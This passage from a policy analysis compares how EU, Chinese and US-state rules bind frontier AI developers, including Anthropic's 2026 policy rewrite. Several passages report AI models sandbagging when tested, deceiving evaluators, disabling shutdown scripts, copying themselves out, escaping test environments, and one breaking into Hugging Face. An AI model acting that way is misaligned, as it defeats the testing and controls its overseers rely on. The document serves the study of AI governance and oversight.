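California's law leaves out the fourth risk. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios for how each risk might lead to harm. Unlike California's law, the Code sets no minimum level of casualties or damage.

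The company then evaluates the model. Its testers must draw out at least as much ability as likely misusers could, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming when it detects a test. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. These rules address a weakness in the case against Alder, the imaginary company whose testers could have kept its model below the company's own threshold by not trying very hard.

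Independent evaluators must also test the model. A company can go without them if the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified, in which case it must allow for the extra uncertainty. Whether or not it uses independent evaluators, the company also estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, but it can express these estimates in words such as "moderate".

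The company compares the results with tiers it has defined for each risk. Tiers must be measurable and based mainly on what the model can do, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. For example, a biological tier might begin where the model enables novices to complete a set of laboratory tasks as reliably as trained students. The company explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It also adds a safety margin in case the tests missed something or the safeguards fail.

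The Code's most demanding promise is that signatories "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they must take measures such as adding safeguards or withholding the model, and then repeat the assessment. California's governor vetoed a bill with a rule about when a company must not release a model, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on condition of amendments that removed a similar rule. The Code's rule also covers development and use, but the company itself determines whether the risks are acceptable.

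The choice of safeguards is also mostly up to the company. The safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to get around them, and the Code lists examples such as filtering requests or initially giving access only to vetted users. The security commitment is more specific. At a minimum, a company must plan for non-state attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It must also plan for insiders, including an AI model trying to copy itself out of the company's systems. This minimum does not cover foreign intelligence services, but a company must consider any other attackers it expects.

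Finally, the company sends the AI Office a model report. The report explains in detail why the risks are acceptable and gives the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It includes all relevant test results, at least five randomly chosen samples of what the model did in each evaluation, and any available reports from outside evaluators. It also outlines how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. A Californian transparency report needs only summaries, but it is public. The EU report goes to officials, and the public may see a shortened version.

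| What the company does | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notifies the Commission about a model above the threshold | Within two weeks of the model meeting it, or of learning that it will |
| Finalises its framework | Within four weeks of that notice, and at least two weeks before release |
| Gives the AI Office the full framework | Within five business days of finalising it |
| Completes the full risk assessment | Before release |
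| Sends the model report | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith and has an interim report |
| Updates the report on its most capable models | At least every six months, with some exceptions |
| Reports a serious incident | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

A company can send the report on the morning of a launch and start selling the model that afternoon, without waiting for an answer.

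### Who decides whether a risk is acceptable

The company makes the first decision by choosing the risk tiers, the size of the safety margin and the level of risk it will accept. Two companies could set quite different limits for biological weapons risk and both follow the Code.

Birch, the other imaginary company, promised only to "consider" safeguards, so it could release a dangerous model without breaking California law. That promise would not satisfy the Code, which would require Birch to define a measurable tier, describe the safeguards a model needs at that tier, and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. Birch could still set the tier very high, or argue that the risk is tolerable without a filter.

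But the AI Office can reject that argument. The duty to mitigate systemic risk is in the Act, so Birch can't defend itself merely by showing that it followed its own document. The Code's signatories also accept that its terms should serve the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and that AI Office guidance counts in interpreting them. A company would therefore find it harder to rely on a convenient reading of an ambiguous sentence, as the Midas Project accused OpenAI of doing in California.

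The Code also requires many measures to be "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond the best practice developers already accept. A company whose tests are only as rigorous as everyone else's does not meet this standard.

The Commission can make vague parts of the Code more specific over time. One of these is the eighth commitment, which requires a company to spread responsibility for risk across its organisation. For example, a company can satisfy it by assigning risk monitoring to a senior executive who does not also run research or product development. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published in October, analyses how to interpret the commitment and turns it into a detailed checklist. The study has no legal force of its own, but a company that ignored it would need a good explanation.

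The AI Office will usually see the full justification only when the model is going on sale, so a rejection would come after the public had access. Since August 2026 it has been able to investigate, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and, in extreme cases, have a model taken off the market. These powers work best when the harm is slow or reversible, and are less useful once someone has downloaded the weights of a dangerous model.

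The other difficulty is that the Act gives officials no number to cite, so they would have to show that a company's reasoning was inadequate, in a field where the company has more data and probably more experts. Soder and Prović named the AI Office's technical capacity as the first challenge for the Code. In October 2026 the Commission was still being criticized over its resources for enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

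Even so, in Abbott and colleagues' terms, the EU delegates more than the US states do. California's attorney general can assess whether a company kept its promise, while the AI Office can also assess whether the promise was good enough.

### Who signed, and why Meta refused

Most of the large developers signed the code. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. The list is down from 26 companies in 2025, but the best-known ones have stayed.

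DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent all signed the Chinese industry's commitments in 2024, but neither they nor any other well-known Chinese developer has signed the Code. The Act still applies to them, because it covers any company that makes a general-purpose model available in the EU, including as a download. A Chinese developer with a model above the threshold would have to prove its compliance without the Code, which is harder. But European officials can't cite a Chinese signature as evidence of good intentions.

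Meta is the one large American developer that openly refused to sign the Code. The day after publication, Meta and Google were both undecided, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*. Google signed, but Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced later that July that Meta would not. He argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers, went far beyond the Act, and would hold back frontier models in Europe and the European businesses that wanted to build on them.

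The charge of overreach has some merit, because Article 55 doesn't mention outside evaluators, forecasts of future capabilities or which executive should monitor risk. The Commission replies that nobody has to follow the Code, which is less reassuring if the AI Office measures every alternative against it. But under Article 56, codes should cover the measures and procedures for managing systemic risk, and it's hard to see how the drafters could have done that without adding detail.

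Meta's point about uncertainty is a weaker reason not to sign. Signatories can't be sure they comply, but a company outside the Code has even less guidance. Refusing makes more sense if a company expects to win looser rules later, or thinks its own methods are better and is willing to defend them to the regulator.

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Code would give companies "a clear, collaborative route to compliance" (IAPP, *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*). *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025) predicted that it would probably shift frontier companies towards safer practices. Soder and Prović think it gives legal weight to an existing international consensus. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had already promised much of what is in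 the Code, which mostly adds templates, deadlines and a regulator.

If that is right, the leading companies gave up little by signing, and a foreign government shouldn't treat it as strong evidence of restraint. The Act would have applied to them whether or not they signed. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported that at the end of July 2026, just before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its safety work matched the Code. The timing suggests that the prospect of enforcement mattered at least as much as the signature.

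### A regulator of other countries' companies

Apart from Mistral, the best-known frontier developers on the list are American, so the EU is mainly setting conditions for foreign companies that want to sell to Europeans. Any company based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before offering a model there.

Unlike most governments that worry about American AI, the EU can regulate companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic itself. Governments that can't must judge whether US law or a US president will restrain them, and neither is likely to. The mission of the US government's AI testing body includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies", and Donald Trump has called existential risk from AI a "hoax". Uuk reports that Virkkunen said in autumn 2026 that the EU would keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite US resistance,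 and would continue enforcing its own rules in the meantime.

The EU can do both because its AI Office can demand evidence from the companies. By contrast, the White House learned of OpenAI's slowdown on its Astra model because the company chose to disclose it. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

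This leverage depends on access to the European market, so a company can avoid it by keeping a model out of Europe. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. A system that a Californian laboratory uses only to speed up its own research may therefore fall outside the AI Office's authority, although it could be among the most dangerous. The US government can also limit what the EU sees, because signatories may remove information from a model report if national security laws require it. Soder and Prović note that the EU's whistleblower directive probably wouldn't protect employees in the United States, where many of the people likely to notice a breach work.

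The EU has few frontier developers, so it can't offer the US or China much restraint in return for theirs. But for models sold in Europe, it can ask the company for evidence instead of relying on either government's assurances. If the company's answer is inadequate, the EU can fine the company or shut it out of the market.

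## How Chinese standards become binding on AI companies

In China, government bodies set the technical rules for AI services, and a company's own safety framework has no special legal status. A company therefore can't escape a duty by keeping its own promises vague, as it could in California. The difficulty for foreign governments is that the Chinese texts that deal most directly with frontier risks are guidance, while most of the binding ones deal with content and consumer protection.

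The two most important organisations are the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main AI regulator, and TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, which also writes AI safety standards. Wang Jingtao is both a deputy director of the CAC and the chairman of TC260, according to the programme of a March 2026 TC260 conference, published by SESEC (2026), an EU-funded project that keeps a European standards expert in China. Companies therefore have good reason to read TC260's advice as a preview of what the regulator will want.

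### From guidance to duty

*What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024) describes two main types of national standard. Mandatory standards usually have the prefix GB, short for the Chinese words for "national standard". Recommended standards have the prefix GB/T and are voluntary. TC260 also issues technical documents under its own label, often as a first draft of a national standard or a substitute until one exists.

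Under China's Standardization Law, nobody may make, sell, import or provide a product or service that fails a mandatory standard. The CAC can also issue regulations, usually together with other ministries, and the national legislature passes laws. The texts that matter for AI companies fit together like this:

| Type of text | Example | Does it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|
| TC260 framework | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026) | No |
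| TC260 technical document or practice guide | Security requirements for generative AI services (2024) | Not by itself |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | The later national standard on the same subject (2025) | Only if a law, regulator or contract requires it |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | Labelling of AI-generated content (2025) | Yes |
| CAC regulation | Interim Measures for generative AI services (2023) | Yes |
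| National law | Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026 | Yes, but its AI clause sets tasks for the state |

Most Chinese AI standards have little to do with catastrophic risk. 祝 (2026), in *智能体互联网从概念走向落地，首套国家级标准体系出炉*, a report for the business outlet Yicai, counts 146 national AI standards projects under way, including ones on deep-learning compilers and AI models for the steel industry. A foreign government that only counted standards would overestimate how much safety regulation China has.

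### How filing gives a voluntary standard force

A non-binding standard can still govern a product launch if the regulator judges the product against it, as happens under China's rules on generative AI.

1. In July 2023, the CAC and six other departments issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services. If a public service could influence opinion or mobilise people, its provider has to carry out a security assessment and file with the CAC. The Measures are broadly worded, and companies needed more detailed instructions.
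2. In March 2024, TC260 supplied the detail in a technical document called TC260-003. Providers were to assess themselves against it and hand in the results when they filed.
3. In May 2024, TC260 published a draft national standard based on that document. According to Geopolitechs, the committee said the standard could guide companies' assessments and "serve as a reference for relevant authorities". The final version, GB/T 45654, took effect in November 2025 as a recommended standard.

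The security requirements never became a mandatory standard. But filing works much like a licence, because officials review the submission and the company waits for them to accept it before launching publicly. A company that ignored the standard would have to persuade officials with its own method. Companies that decline to sign the EU's Code of Practice are in a similar position, except that they can start selling a model before the AI Office reaches a view.

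The TC260 document is also much more precise than the American laws or the EU's Code. The provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions in a bank of forbidden requests. It may refuse no more than 5% of the legitimate questions in another bank, a limit meant to keep companies from blocking every sensitive subject.

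These pass marks apply mainly to content. The document lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of other people's rights. It also advises providers to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself, or help with malware or with biological and chemical weapons, but it has no separate test for any of these dangers.

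If Birch launched its model in Shanghai, an answer that helped a novice make a biological weapon would presumably count as prohibited content. But a pass mark of 90% or 95% suits harms that are frequent and individually small. A model could pass while failing the few questions that mattered most. The test also samples the model's answers to a set of questions, whereas the EU's Code requires testers to draw out as much ability as a determined misuser could. Birch might therefore get its dangerous model approved, even though it would be under tighter official control than in California.

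The Interim Measures also don't cover a model that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory could keep a very capable system for its own research without filing anything. The American and European laws have a similar limit.

Companies can influence these requirements, though they can't rewrite them. TC260-003 required anyone building a service on another company's foundation model to use one registered with the authorities. Chinese companies and many experts objected, and the national draft less than three months later dropped the requirement. The draft also replaced a rule to suspend users after three forbidden inputs in a row, or five in a day, with a vaguer duty to act against repeated ones. Geopolitechs interprets the first change as a clear policy shift in response to industry.

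Recommended standards have this kind of practical force outside generative AI too. In June 2026, TC260 proposed adding AI requirements to its recommended standard on personal information. Li and Zhou, in *China proposes significant amendments to the National Standard on Personal Information Protection*, expect the amendments to shape compliance and enforcement even though they aren't legally binding. The approach may also spread to newer products. A recent five-year plan for digital development calls for better assessment and filing of AI agents, human-like services, and models that run on users' devices, according to legal scholar Zhao Jingwu's *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* (2026), a commentary in the official newspaper Legal Daily (法治日报).

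A foreign government therefore can't reliably tell from a Chinese standard's label how binding it is. The government has to find out whether a regulator requires compliance before a product can go on sale, which it can't learn from the standard alone.

### What Framework 3.0 says about losing control

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* is the Chinese text closest in subject to a Western safety framework, but it is also among the least binding. TC260 published Version 1.0 in September 2024 and has published a new version every September since. The framework is a national guide to AI risks and ways to manage them, so it resembles a company's framework more in subject than in purpose.

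In an interview with the state broadcaster CCTV, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (央视新闻, 2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng described how the framework has changed. Version 1.0 focused on flaws in the technology and dangers in its use. Version 2.0 added wider effects, such as those on employment and ethics, and principles for trustworthy AI. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw Version 2.0 as a sign of growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control. The third version puts more emphasis on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, because they can now cause harm in the physical world.

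TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) shares many of American companies' concerns. Its preface says that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and that people need to watch whether they will lose the ability to predict and control its pace and direction. One of the framework's five principles covers loss of control and calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses so that AI always remains under human control.

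The framework also lists models that gain access or resources without permission, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. TC260 cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into outside systems to improve their scores. The last case sounds very much like the break-in at Hugging Face by an unreleased OpenAI model, although TC260 doesn't name a company. In a separate section, TC260 warns that an agent with a legitimate task could launch a cyberattack on its own initiative, in severe cases without warning.

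The framework's general principles are more tentative on catastrophic risk. They call for "actively" researching shared guidelines for dealing with it, which gives researchers and diplomats something to work on but creates no obligation a company could violate. California's SB 53 at least defines catastrophic risk and requires companies to address it.

TC260 also objects to closed models whose makers design the safeguards alone, under rules that outsiders can't easily see or audit. A Chinese official might make a similar complaint about an American company's framework. But the same catalogue of risks also includes foreign export controls that cut off chips and software. Someone looking for evidence of Chinese restraint has to separate concern about dangerous AI from concern about losing the means to build it.

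Wen says Framework 3.0 is guidance, not mandatory law, but also calls it a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies, and thinks companies that follow it will gain users' trust. The filing of generative AI services shows that regulators could plausibly use the framework this way. Filing worked because a binding regulation created the assessment and a detailed document set out how to pass it. A broad statement that AI should stay under human control would need the same kind of regulation and detailed document before an official could fail a company for ignoring it.

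TC260 can supply the detail through standards, but the process is slow. AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the consultancy Concordia AI, explained in spring 2026 that the committee had published a plan in January 2025 for standards to implement the first framework. The committee had not yet updated that plan for version 2.0 of the framework, and version 3.0 was only months away. In March 2026, TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, which should help. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, which has published its own safety framework. Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks at the group's first meeting, while TC260's priorities for the year included agents, safety guardrails, human-like services and personal information.

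The tests are also unfinished. In 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), another CCTV report, one expert described a system that combines companies' self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. But an official at a technical centre of the CAC's parent body said that regular professional testing still had to catch up in checking for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails.

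### The mandatory AI standards

China's mandatory standard for labelling AI-generated content, GB 45438, has been in force since 1 September 2025. Companies have to put visible or audible labels on certain AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and record the content's origin in the file's metadata. A CAC regulation that took effect the same day creates these duties, and the standard specifies how to meet them. The labels help people recognise synthetic content, but officials can't use them to judge whether the model behind it is dangerous.

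SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026), a report on TC260's meetings that spring, describes two more mandatory standards that are on the way.

One draft standard covers human-like interactive services, such as chatbots that act as companions. The CAC issued its regulation on these services in April 2026, and TC260 is revising the draft to match. The working group's leaders expect approval in April 2027. The draft sets basic and enhanced levels of requirements for data security, content safety and risk management. Its drafters have argued about users who become too dependent on a chatbot, how to delete its memory of them, and how to protect children. These problems are real, but a US official worried about Chinese biological weapons or runaway AI would learn very little from the standard.

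The other, on AI agents, is more relevant. According to SESEC, the CAC proposed it and the state-owned operator China Mobile leads the drafting. It covers the whole life of an agent application, from design to operation, and binds manufacturers, developers and operators. The proposed requirements include:

- identifying the agent and controlling its access to systems, tools and data
- having a person intervene in high-risk operations
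- protecting the agent's inputs and outputs
- keeping logs and monitoring the agent as it works
- blocking abnormal behaviour and shutting the agent down in an emergency.

Under rules like these, an agent that pays a small firm's bills might have to get a person's approval before a large transfer and record each payment. If it started moving money to unknown accounts, the operator would need a way to stop it. The same controls would be useful if a much more capable agent tried to copy itself to another computer, provided they still worked against a system that was trying to get around them. Framework 3.0 describes models that disabled their own shutdown scripts, so a standard that only required a shutdown function would miss part of the problem.

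SESEC reports three objections to the plan to make the agent standard mandatory: the definition of an agent is unclear, the technology is immature, and binding rules introduced too early could hold back innovation. The first seems the strongest. In May 2026, three government agencies defined an agent as a system that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act by itself. That definition might cover a very wide range of software, and a company needs to know whether a rule applies before it can follow it. The other two are weaker arguments against requiring a log or an emergency stop, since those precautions matter most while a technology is unreliable.

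宜 (2026) reported in *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项*, a July article in a Chinese telecoms newspaper, that the Standardization Administration had gone ahead and formally approved the agent standard as a mandatory project. The standard focuses on products and services for the public, and 宜 expects it to provide a legal basis for supervision, testing and market access. Approval only allows drafting to proceed, and by early December TC260 did not appear to have released a full draft for public comment.

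TC260 is also working on non-binding advice about agents. At the end of July it opened a two-week consultation on a practice guide to how agents interact securely, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation on Network Security Standard Practice*. Chinese regulation had mostly covered content moderation and training data until then, and MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) noted that the rules would extend it to systems that can act by themselves.

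### The Cybersecurity Law and a possible AI law

China's national Cybersecurity Law has included an AI clause since amendments took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Zhao's commentary in 法治日报, the state will support AI research, improve ethical norms, strengthen risk monitoring, risk assessment and safety supervision, and promote the technology's healthy development. It will also use AI to improve cybersecurity.

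All of these are tasks for the state. The clause does not require a company to test a frontier model or delay its release, so a company would find it hard to break. Zhao, however, sees it as a basis for interpreting what developers, providers, deployers and users of agents must each do. The clause may well help regulators justify a stricter rule later. But Zhao also argues that current duties may not cover all the ways agents create risk, which suggests that the clause leaves some of those risks uncovered.

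A general AI law could do more, and the government says it wants one. In May 2026, China's cabinet planned to speed up comprehensive legislation on the "healthy development" of AI. The legislature's plan for the year was more cautious and included only research and drafting, with a review if circumstances allowed. In November, an official of the state planning agency again promised to speed up work on a basic and comprehensive law and on safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a report by the business outlet Caixin (财新网), noted that China still had no national law devoted to AI.

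Some scholars want to slow the process down. In the Legal Daily (法治日报) interview *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences argues for narrow rules first and a unified law once regulators better understand the technology and its uses. But Zhi also wants to move algorithm filing and safety assessment from ministry regulations into higher-level law, to give them more authority. That would strengthen the most effective part of the current system, but it would not necessarily extend the system to cover frontier risks.

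In early 2026, scholars at the same academy also outlined a model law under which developers would monitor and assess extreme risks that could lead to catastrophe through loss of control. AI Safety in China judged that a national law, if there is one, was now more likely to cover extreme risks, but that its timing and passage were uncertain. The government has since promised to hurry, which makes a law more likely but gives little indication of what it will contain.

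### Whether the frontier-safety pledges have become law

The binding rules that the Chinese government is now writing overlap much less with companies' earlier frontier-safety pledges than shared terms such as "risk assessment" and "loss of control" suggest. This table compares the rules with specific promises. The first three rows cover the promises in the Seoul and Chinese industry commitments of 2024, and the last covers later pledges on agents.

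| What companies promised | Binding Chinese counterpart in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| To publish a safety framework | None |
| To define an intolerable level of risk and hold back a model that exceeds it | None |
| To test models before release | Partial: the security assessment for filing, mostly about content |
| To monitor agents and cut them off in an emergency | None yet: the mandatory agent standard is in drafting |

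Chinese law has no equivalent of the promise that matters most to other countries, which is to hold back a dangerous model. Officials could reject the filing for a model that alarmed them, and the Chinese state has many other ways to stop a company. But that would be a decision by the government of the day, and a foreign government couldn't point to a rule that required it.

Commitments on agent safety have come closest to being codified, but some of them came after the state had begun work on a mandatory standard. Thirteen Chinese companies signed commitments in February 2026, shortly before the CAC's proposal for the standard became public. In November, twenty organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, launched a new pledge at a conference in Wuzhen. *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (崔, 2026), a report for the state-run Science and Technology Daily, lists risk assessment, monitoring and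 emergency cut-offs among the pledge's measures, partly to stop agents from getting out of control. By then, the mandatory standard had been an official project for months. The February signatories may have helped prepare for a law, but the November signatories could already expect the state to require what they were promising.

China's approach is arguably still the stronger one, because a company can't weaken a mandatory standard by revising its own published policy. If the agent standard requires an emergency shutdown, every company it covers will need one. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, such a standard would combine high obligation with fairly high precision, a combination the American state laws lack.

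Companies help write China's state standards, so the contrast with rules that companies write themselves is less sharp than it looks. China Mobile leads the drafting of the agent standard, and TC260's AI safety working group has 89 member organisations, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Companies also won looser requirements in the draft standard for generative AI, but they cannot change a standard on their own.

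The main weakness of the Chinese approach is that its rules all concern products for the public. Those in force mostly govern what content a public AI service may produce, how companies label it and how they handle data. The next ones will protect people who grow attached to chatbots and, more usefully, control what agents can do on a user's behalf. None yet limits the abilities of a model in training or requires a company to find out whether its newest system could help build a biological weapon.

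For a foreign government, that weakness matters more than how binding the rules are. If TC260 finishes the agent standard as planned, US officials could reasonably expect a Chinese agent on the market to have a log and a way to shut it down. They couldn't infer that DeepSeek or Alibaba would stop developing a model that proved too dangerous to release, because no Chinese standard requires them to stop.

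## What the law does when a company weakens its framework

A Chinese AI company can't amend a national standard on its own, but a company covered by California's SB 53 can amend the framework that the state enforces against it. The simplest way to escape a law that enforces a company's own text is therefore to amend the text. Alder, the imaginary company that promised a filter on biological weapons requests and then released its model without one, broke the law only because the promise was still in its framework on release day. Deleting the promise the day before would have given Alder a much better defence.

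### The rules on amendment

Under SB 53, as reproduced by Public.law, a large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need anyone's approval, and the law doesn't forbid changes that weaken the framework.

The wording seems to let a company change its framework before publishing the new version. Alder could delete its promise on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and explain the change four weeks later. California might argue that a company has to comply with the framework it has published, so the old version still applied on Tuesday. The Act doesn't clearly settle this, but Alder could avoid the argument by publishing the new version on Monday evening.

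The section doesn't define "material", so the company makes the first judgement about which changes need explaining. The section also sets no standard for a good justification, so "a rival is about to launch" would presumably be enough if true. A false reason would be riskier because of the ban on misleading statements.

A company could use SB 53 to make its own framework harder to change. The law requires the framework to cover ten topics, including how the company revisits and updates it. Alder could use that section to promise 60 days' notice before weakening anything, and the state could enforce the promise, at least until Alder amended it.

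New York and Illinois copied California's rule. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes the same yearly review and 30-day deadline for New York, and Levi and colleagues report both for Illinois. New York's new office might be able to require more, since it can make rules.

The EU's Code of Practice is stricter. A company that signs it agrees to reassess its framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has grounds to think that the framework is inadequate or that it isn't following the framework. Each new version needs a changelog explaining what changed and why, and the company must send the full text to the AI Office. The AI Office doesn't approve new versions in advance, but the AI Act's own duties still apply whatever the company deletes from its framework.

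| | Who can change the text | What a change requires | Who can object to a weaker version |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The company | Publication and a justification within 30 days, if the change is material | Nobody, if the required topics are still there |
| New York | The company | The same | The state, if the description is no longer detailed |
| Illinois | The company | The same | Nobody, if the required topics are still there |
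| EU Code of Practice | The company | A changelog, and the full text to the AI Office within five business days | The AI Office, if the company no longer mitigates systemic risk adequately |
| Chinese national standards | The state | A decision by the standards bodies | Companies and experts, by lobbying |

In China, companies can lobby for looser standards, but any change applies to the whole industry, and a single company can't time it to suit a launch. Chinese companies also have few published frameworks to weaken. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade AI companies, found that DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had not published one. A foreign government therefore has to worry less about one Chinese company's competitive position and more about the state's priorities.

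### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 did. The Future of Life Institute calls it a "walk-back" on pause commitments and urges the company to reverse it.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy opened with a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. If those safeguards weren't ready, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those measures failed too, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security against theft, delete its weights. It also promised to pause training of any equally capable model until the security was in place.

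In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped the opening commitment and the pause. Safety goals now go into a published roadmap, and the company describes them as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". The main changes were these:

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready for a more dangerous model | Pause or restrict the model | Delay only in two scenarios that depend on competitors |
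| Protection of weights against theft by states | Required once a model could dramatically speed up AI progress | Recommended for the whole industry |
| A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Written case that the risks from its goals are acceptable | Threshold removed |
| Help for novices with chemical or biological weapons | Stronger safeguards required | The same safeguards kept, whatever competitors do |
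| Reports on overall risk | None required | Every three to six months, including some internal models |

Anthropic's old promise to pause was weaker than it sounded. The company had put its stronger safeguards in place in May 2025, so it had already met the condition for that particular pause. The rest of the promise covered later models, and Anthropic had never fully defined the safeguards they would need. A footnote also let the company lower its requirements if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. If it did so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

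GovAI found that the original 2023 policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", and that Anthropic broadened the exception in the second version. A change to a footnote therefore made the company's main promise much more conditional, well before the rewrite that drew the criticism. If a company made a similar change to a framework under SB 53, the company itself would be the first to decide whether the change was material.

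Anthropic said it rewrote its framework in 2026 partly because its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic therefore had a weak case for persuading other companies or governments to act, and the political climate was hostile to regulation. It also said that some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. It cited a RAND study which found that the highest level of security for model weights was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

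Anthropic could have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily. It said this would have undermined the policy's purpose, and I think it deserves some credit for not doing it. According to GovAI, Anthropic also argued that the old rules gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because the admission could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

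In a statement reported by Firstpost, Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, although SB 53 was already in force. Evidently, Anthropic didn't think a law that enforced each company's own framework would keep its competitors careful enough.

Critics accept much of this but still object. thezvi thinks it is better to break a commitment openly than silently, but complains that Anthropic has replaced firm barriers with arguments that Anthropic itself finds reasonable. GovAI points out that a pause would have credibly signaled that the company considered the danger serious, and might have pushed others to act. A report that admits high risk while justifying the release won't have the same effect. GovAI still came to view the update more positively, partly because of the new reports and partly because it had never thought a pause was likely.

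GovAI's most practical criticism is that Anthropic could have kept more unconditional promises. It could have committed to a minimum level of spending on its safety goals, or required the board's approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Neither would have put it far behind competitors, so the argument about racing doesn't explain why the company left them out.

### What SB 53 required of Anthropic

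California's SB 53 requires a company to publish and justify changes to its framework. That rule didn't apply to the rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy, because the policy isn't Anthropic's framework under the Act. The rule covers the separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published in December 2025 to comply with SB 53 and other laws. Anthropic said the older policy would remain voluntary.

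Anthropic's own rules on changes were stricter than the state's. Version 2.2 of its framework required board approval, consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and publication before a change took effect. Version 3.0 slightly relaxed the publication rule, allowing Anthropic to publish a change as late as the day it took effect.

Even if the Responsible Scaling Policy had been the legal document, Anthropic could have dropped the pause without breaking the law. It published the new text and a detailed justification on the day the change took effect, well within the 30 days.

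When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it wrote that SB 53 would stop companies from "quietly" abandoning their transparency practices. The amendment rule likewise requires a company to announce that it is weakening its framework, but doesn't stop it from doing so.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements probably covers the voluntary policy, so a company would be taking a legal risk if it kept advertising a pause it no longer intended to carry out. This gives companies a reason to delete promises they don't mean to keep, which makes the policy more accurate but less reassuring to a foreign government.

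Anthropic might have more trouble putting the new approach into the framework it gives the AI Office. Version 3.0 lets the company go ahead with a model partly because competitors' models already impose similar risks, even if it considers industry-wide risk high. The board and the trust must approve the risk report if it relies heavily on this argument. But companies that sign the EU's Code promise to proceed only if they find a model's own systemic risks acceptable, so officials would have grounds to object.

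### How strong the frameworks were when SB 53 took effect

If a law enforces whatever companies have written, it matters how much they had written when the law began. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk management group, published scores for twelve frameworks in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect.

For each of their 780 individual scores, they recorded the relevant passages, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. They mostly assessed whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and some of the scoring was subjective. The low overall scores reflected poor results in all four areas:

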